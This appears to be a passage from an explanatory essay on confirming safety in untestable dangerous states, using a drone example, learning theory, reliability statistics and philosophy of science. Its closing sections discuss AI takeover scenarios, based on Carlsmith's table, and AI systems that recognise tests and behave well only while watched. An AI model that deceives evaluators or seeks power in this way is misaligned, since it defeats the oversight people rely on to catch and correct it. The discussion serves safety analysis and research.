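People can also help by showing the system what to do when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to explain why some outside help is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell them apart, and it gets only one try.

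*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) provides the basic theory. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a in situation x avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

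The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·|x − x′|.

Suppose L is 0.1 per metre and the mentor has shown the drone what to do at 1.5 m. Copying that action at 1.4 m adds at most one percentage point to the risk at that step. The agent does not need the value of L, but the guarantee gets weaker as L grows.

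This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, situations range from 0 to 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe, so about 450,000 of them leave the agent with roughly a 0.001% chance of avoiding one.

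The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. For some families, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, so that an opponent can't choose each one precisely to trap the agent. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and limits the number of mistakes. To limit the harm from each mistake, the agent follows a prediction only if the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise it asks. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

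### How often the agent has to ask

In the 2025 version of the theorem, the bounds on regret and on the share of steps on which the system asks a question both contain the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation.

| n | Factor for a million steps | Increase in T that halves the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 2 | 0.10 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.53 | about 4 million times |

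The limits also depend on L, on the difficulty of the family of rules, and on the range of situations, so the table gives only the rate of improvement. For a drone described by two numbers, height and speed, the need for help falls fairly quickly. For a system described by ten numbers, it hardly falls within any practical period under this worst-case bound. The longer the agent will run, the closer two situations must be for it to treat them as similar. With two numbers, they must be within 0.1 of each other for a run of a thousand steps and within 0.01 for a run of a million.

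In the 2024 paper, the mentor is judged on the same situations that the agent encountered, so a drone that has steered itself into a descent it cannot recover from does no worse from then on than a mentor who takes over in the same position. In the 2025 paper, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and each follows its own course. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approaches zero, even though the agent can never start again.

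The agent must still recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The 2025 paper discusses X-rays on which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent. A better measure would treat the two spots as different, but someone has to know about the jump to choose it. Similarly, under Model B, the thrust that holds the drone steady at 1.01 m lets it accelerate towards the floor at 0.99 m. An agent that compares heights would see a 2 cm difference and copy the thrust without asking.

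The system must also ask early enough. In these models the mentor answers immediately, but a drone at 0.8 m, descending at 2 m/s, has only about a tenth of a second before it must brake, even in Model A. The system would have to ask a human pilot before the descent began.

### When the helper has no experience either

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so a mentor who does not know about a hazard can lead the agent into it. Suppose the pilot, too, has flown only above 1 m and would make the descent from 0.8 m in the usual way. If Model B is true and such descents end in a crash 95% of the time, an agent that copies the pilot perfectly also crashes 95% of the time, yet has zero regret. The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's design has the same weakness. In the theory of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor always names an action and cannot reply "I don't know".

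Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. A mentor can learn from their own flights, from physics or from accident records. For instance, the expert who collected the data for *Neural Lander* flew the drone by hand as low as 5 cm.

A mentor can also be safe without understanding the hazard. A pilot who never flies below 1 m will not hit the floor, whichever of Models A, B and C is correct, and an agent that learns from this pilot will be just as safe. But neither will find out whether the air below 1 m is harmless.

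## Can some regions never be confirmed?

A more determined explorer, a longer test or a better theory might still show whether the air below 1 m is harmless. But arguments from learning theory, statistics, the philosophy of science and the debate about advanced AI suggest that some dangerous regions will stay unconfirmed whatever anyone tries.

### An agent that tries everything

If an agent were certain to end up acting as well as possible in any environment, it would leave no important question open. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal. Let V* be the highest expected reward, with later rewards discounted, that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position, and let V be the expected reward of the agent's own policy, discounted in the same way. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V* − V shrinks to zero in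 every environment of a chosen class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over time does.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with the strong guarantee ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The theorem requires that the class include every environment a computer program could simulate, and that the real environment contain no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. "Incapacitated" means that, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, like a drone that has lost its rotors and can no longer crash itself or do much else.

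The proof shows that the agent has to try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose the drone often has the chance to dive below 1 m but only ever does so twice.
2. Some program can simulate an environment that matches the real one until the third dive and then pays the maximum reward forever. The drone's observations fit this environment as well as the real one.
3. In the invented environment, the drone could earn the maximum by diving once more. Because it never does, its reward stays below the maximum by a gap that does not shrink to zero, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
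4. A drone with the guarantee must therefore dive a third time. The same argument then requires a fourth dive, and so on forever.
5. If every dive has at least a 1% chance of destroying the drone, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 dives and 0.004% after 1,000.

A similar proof covers the weak version. Under either definition, destruction is not a failure. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent trapped in an inescapable "hell" is optimal by definition, because no policy could do better from there.

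### Stopping with the question unanswered

Designers can avoid this outcome by not requiring the guarantee. An agent that only maximises its expected reward under its own beliefs may stop exploring, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter show with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to action 1 never giving a reward and a 25% probability to it giving one from the start, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step.

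At the start, trying action 1 once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is below 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks to action 0 and never finds out whether action 1 started giving rewards later.

This agent loses only one step's reward when a try fails. If it lost all future reward, even the first try would be worth only 0.25, so the agent would never try.

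One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. He could have settled it well enough in practice by watching other things fall. An agent with the guarantee can't treat that evidence as final, because its class of environments includes one where everything else falls but he flies.

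The theorem therefore depends heavily on how broad the class is. SafeMDP assumes fixed terrain and a slope limit, which rule out an environment that changes for no visible reason on the third dive. Cohen, Catt and Hutter keep the broad class but let a mentor do the exploring, as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic design. Their agent, Mentee, defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and it has a similar guarantee that it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

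### Three billion hours without a failure

Even when testing is harmless, it may take too long. Suppose a drone completes n independent flights without a crash, and each flight has the same crash probability p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so with 95% confidence the crash rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who report no complications. After 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 1%.

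If a machine runs continuously and fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on λ is therefore about 3/t. Showing that the machine fails at most once in a billion hours on average would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 342 years.

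*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites this target as the requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. The paper argues that the target isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten the test. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, extrapolation gave a low enough rate for a ten-hour flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

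Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. But if the teams make some of the same mistakes and joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing none. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

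Prior knowledge could fill the gap, but it would have to be very strong. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To be confident about a much longer period, they would need to have had good reason for it before the test.

### What the count leaves out

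The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on how often a system fails in the way people currently use it. Suppose that flights that stay above 1 m never crash, a share q of all flights go below 1 m, and those flights crash with probability r. The overall crash rate is q × r. After 3,000 flights without a crash, q × r is at most about 0.1%. If one flight in a thousand goes below 1 m, r could still be 100%. If no flights go below 1 m, the record puts no limit on r, and more flights of the same kind will not help, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish Model A from Model B.

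A new customer who lands the drone after every flight has a q of 1 and a crash risk of r, so the drone's excellent record is irrelevant to that customer. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

But engineers rarely rely on counting alone. They can build a bridge to carry more than its expected load, test a prototype, or make small changes to a design that has worked for years. These methods give good reasons for confidence when behaviour changes gradually and engineers know what puts the structure under stress. Software often meets neither condition, because a tiny change in input can send a program down a completely different path.

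Designers can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from any one part. Under British nuclear guidance, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate systems had to provide the rest of the protection. But those systems must not share a weakness with the software, or they could all fail together.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was then often whether the test equipment was right. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed limit to what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and what people know about similar systems.

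### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if scientists can state them but cannot answer them. One of his examples was whether 150 millirem of radiation, close to the yearly limit regulators had accepted, causes mutations in mice. A dose of 30 roentgens (roughly 30,000 millirem) doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem increases the rate by 0.5%. Confirming that increase directly with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice.

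Scientists can extrapolate from higher doses, but the answer depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the effect is proportional to the square of the dose. If so, the increase would be only 0.0025%, which is 200 times smaller than if the effect were proportional to the dose itself.

Weinberg also considered catastrophic reactor accidents. Analysts multiplied the failure rates of individual components and got figures such as one accident in ten million years of reactor operation. Nobody could prove that the analysts had listed every way a reactor might fail. A direct test would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which would produce only one accident on average.

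Weinberg proposed answering the scientific parts first and then arguing about the rest in hearings where each side can cross-examine the other. Cross-examination may reveal a hidden assumption, but it can't replace the missing data.

A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objects that the term mixes questions scientists can never answer with questions they cannot answer yet. The mouse question may be of the second kind. Researchers can now count new mutations across an animal's whole genome instead of looking for changes in a few visible traits, so they would probably need far fewer mice. Similarly, a drone cannot measure the air at 20 cm without flying there, but a person could measure it with a wind gauge on a pole.

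### Why a model of an open system is never verified

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues more generally that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. One reason is that natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always affect them. For the drone, this might be an extractor fan that somebody installs next month. Another reason is that different models can give the same results, so if Model A predicts safe flights and the flights are safe, it doesn't follow that Model A is true.

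They accept that successful predictions can confirm a model, but only partially, and that scientists can judge which of several models is better. They think models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors call validation essential, others call it impossible, and others say that scientists can only show a model to be wrong. Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. If it means showing that a model is accurate enough for a particular purpose, the drone's engineers only need to know whether the push near the floor is weak enough for the drone to stop in time. They do not need the true theory of air.

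The argument also applies to safe regions. No number of flights proves that hovering at 1.5 m will be safe tomorrow, yet people reasonably rely on it. Hovering differs from dangerous states in practice because engineers can easily collect more evidence about it and can usually survive a surprise.

### The chance that the safety argument is flawed

When evidence is indirect, people have to trust the reasoning that connects it to the danger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk applies only if the calculation is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If q is the chance of such a flaw, r the calculated risk and s the risk if there is a flaw, then

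total risk = (1 − q)·r + q·s.

Suppose the drone's engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on landing, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something that raises the risk to 20%. The total risk is then about 0.2%, some 2,000 times the calculated figure. Reducing the calculated figure further would hardly change the total.

Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could cause a global disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference on catastrophic risks, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the argument is surely far greater than that, so the figure can't be the whole risk.

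A flawed argument does not make disaster likely, though, because s may also be tiny. Independent arguments help too. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. For the collider, physicists can point out that cosmic rays have caused higher-energy collisions throughout the Earth's history. This argument relies much less on a theory of what such collisions produce. But Knight and Leveson's 27 programs showed that people working separately can make the same mistakes.

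The values of q and s are usually guesses, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision makers often have to use rough probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. That seems right. The formula is most useful for showing when further work on r is pointless and the engineers should look for an overlooked fan instead.

### The first critical try

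In the debate about advanced AI, the dangerous region is a situation in which a system could permanently take control from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems because people survive their failures. But once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Alignment, the work of giving AI systems aims that are safe for people, would therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try". He thinks people could solve the problem with unlimited attempts.

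The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, separates this argument from weaker claims that sound similar. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker assumes it is not poisoned and would not get to learn from a mistake, but a mistake is extremely unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, because they have learned enough from similar situations with lower stakes. The dispute is whether people can learn enough in this way to succeed with AI on the first critical try.

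Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could take power from nearly everyone:

| Situation | What would have to happen | Can people avoid getting into it? |
|---|---|---|
| One system could take over alone | That system tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Several systems could take over together | They all try, and coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
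| Several systems could take over without coordinating, within a short period | They all seek power at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Harder still, because preventing communication is not enough |
| The same, over a long period | They all seek power at some point, and people fail to correct it | Easier than the short-period case, because people have more time to respond |

People might not realise they had reached the first of these moments. Surviving it would not end the problem, because the next system might be more powerful.

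A trustworthy AI system and one that is waiting for a chance to take over may behave identically whenever an attempt would fail, just as Models A and B agree about every flight above 1 m. Testing is harder here than for the drone, because the air behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing, but an AI system that can recognise a test might behave well in it and badly in the real situation that the test imitates.

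### Evidence from weaker systems

The main reply is that evidence about AI systems can build up before the stakes become extreme. Carlsmith notes that developers might catch a system trying to seize power and learn from the attempt. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) bases a strategy on this. It prioritizes building and testing safeguards that let developers detect and correct a misaligned system, instead of relying on getting alignment right the first time.

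Some researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence so far does little to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

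A record of passed tests is better evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably have failed. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their training method produces deceptive systems. Ten weaker systems then pass a test that would catch a deceptive one 30% of the time. If the chances of being caught are independent, the probability that the method produces deceptive systems falls to about 0.7%. If deceptive systems always recognise the test and pass it, the probability stays at 20%, however many systems the developers test.

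Developers could estimate how often a test catches deception by running it on systems they have deliberately trained to deceive. They would have to assume that these systems resemble ones that become deceptive by accident, and that more capable systems are no better at hiding their deception. Such lower-stakes tests can provide strong evidence, but its strength depends on these assumptions, which are hardest to check at the level of capability where they matter most.

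### A boundary that someone can measure

Engineers who only want to keep a drone out of danger can rely on a boundary within air they have tested, such as the level set in Fisac and colleagues' result. This largely resolves the objections from exploration and statistics if the drone can do its job above 1 m, but not if it has to land.

For AI, a similar boundary would be a level of capability below which no system could take over. Carlsmith proposes keeping the world strong enough relative to every system, which would keep people on the safe side of that boundary. But a drone can measure its height with an altimeter, and it has to pass 1 m to get from 1.2 m to 0.8 m. Nobody has an equally good measure of the ability to take over, and a new system may be much more capable than the one before. Carlsmith also thinks there may be no sharp boundary, only a series of systems with a growing chance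 of taking over.

### Laws that reach untested cases

Without dropping a particular drone, an engineer can predict that it will hit the ground at roughly 30 m/s if it falls from 50 m with its rotors off. The law of gravity has held in so many tests, under such varied conditions, that demanding another would be unreasonable. American weapons laboratories likewise combine physical laws with old test results to assess warheads they are not allowed to detonate.

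This is the best answer to the claim that only entering a state can confirm a prediction about it. It works when the law has held across the kind of change that separates the tested cases from the new one, and when the engineers know what else is present, such as an extractor fan. In the radiation case, scientists knew the effect of high doses but were unsure which law connected it to the effect of low ones. No law comparable to gravity yet predicts how an AI system's aims will affect its behaviour when it gains a new kind of power.

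### Confirmation in degrees

Most decisions do not require certainty. Suppose the engineers give Model A a probability of 90% and Model B 10%, and they send an identical, expendable drone below 1 m. It would return safely 99% of the time under Model A but only 20% of the time under Model B, in which the fan that causes the pull is off one day in five. If the drone returns, the probability of Model B falls to 2.2%. If it returns again on another, unrelated day, the probability falls to about 0.45%. A second flight on the same afternoon would add almost nothing, because the fan would probably still be off.

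The region is now partly confirmed for the original drone, which has never entered it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend describing safety evidence this way, by making a claim about the failure rate and separately stating how confident the engineers are in it.

Whether a 0.45% chance of being wrong is low enough depends on what the engineers could lose. For a cheap drone, it probably is. For an airliner that is allowed to fail catastrophically only once in a billion hours, a one-in-220 chance of being wrong about the air near the runway would be far too high.
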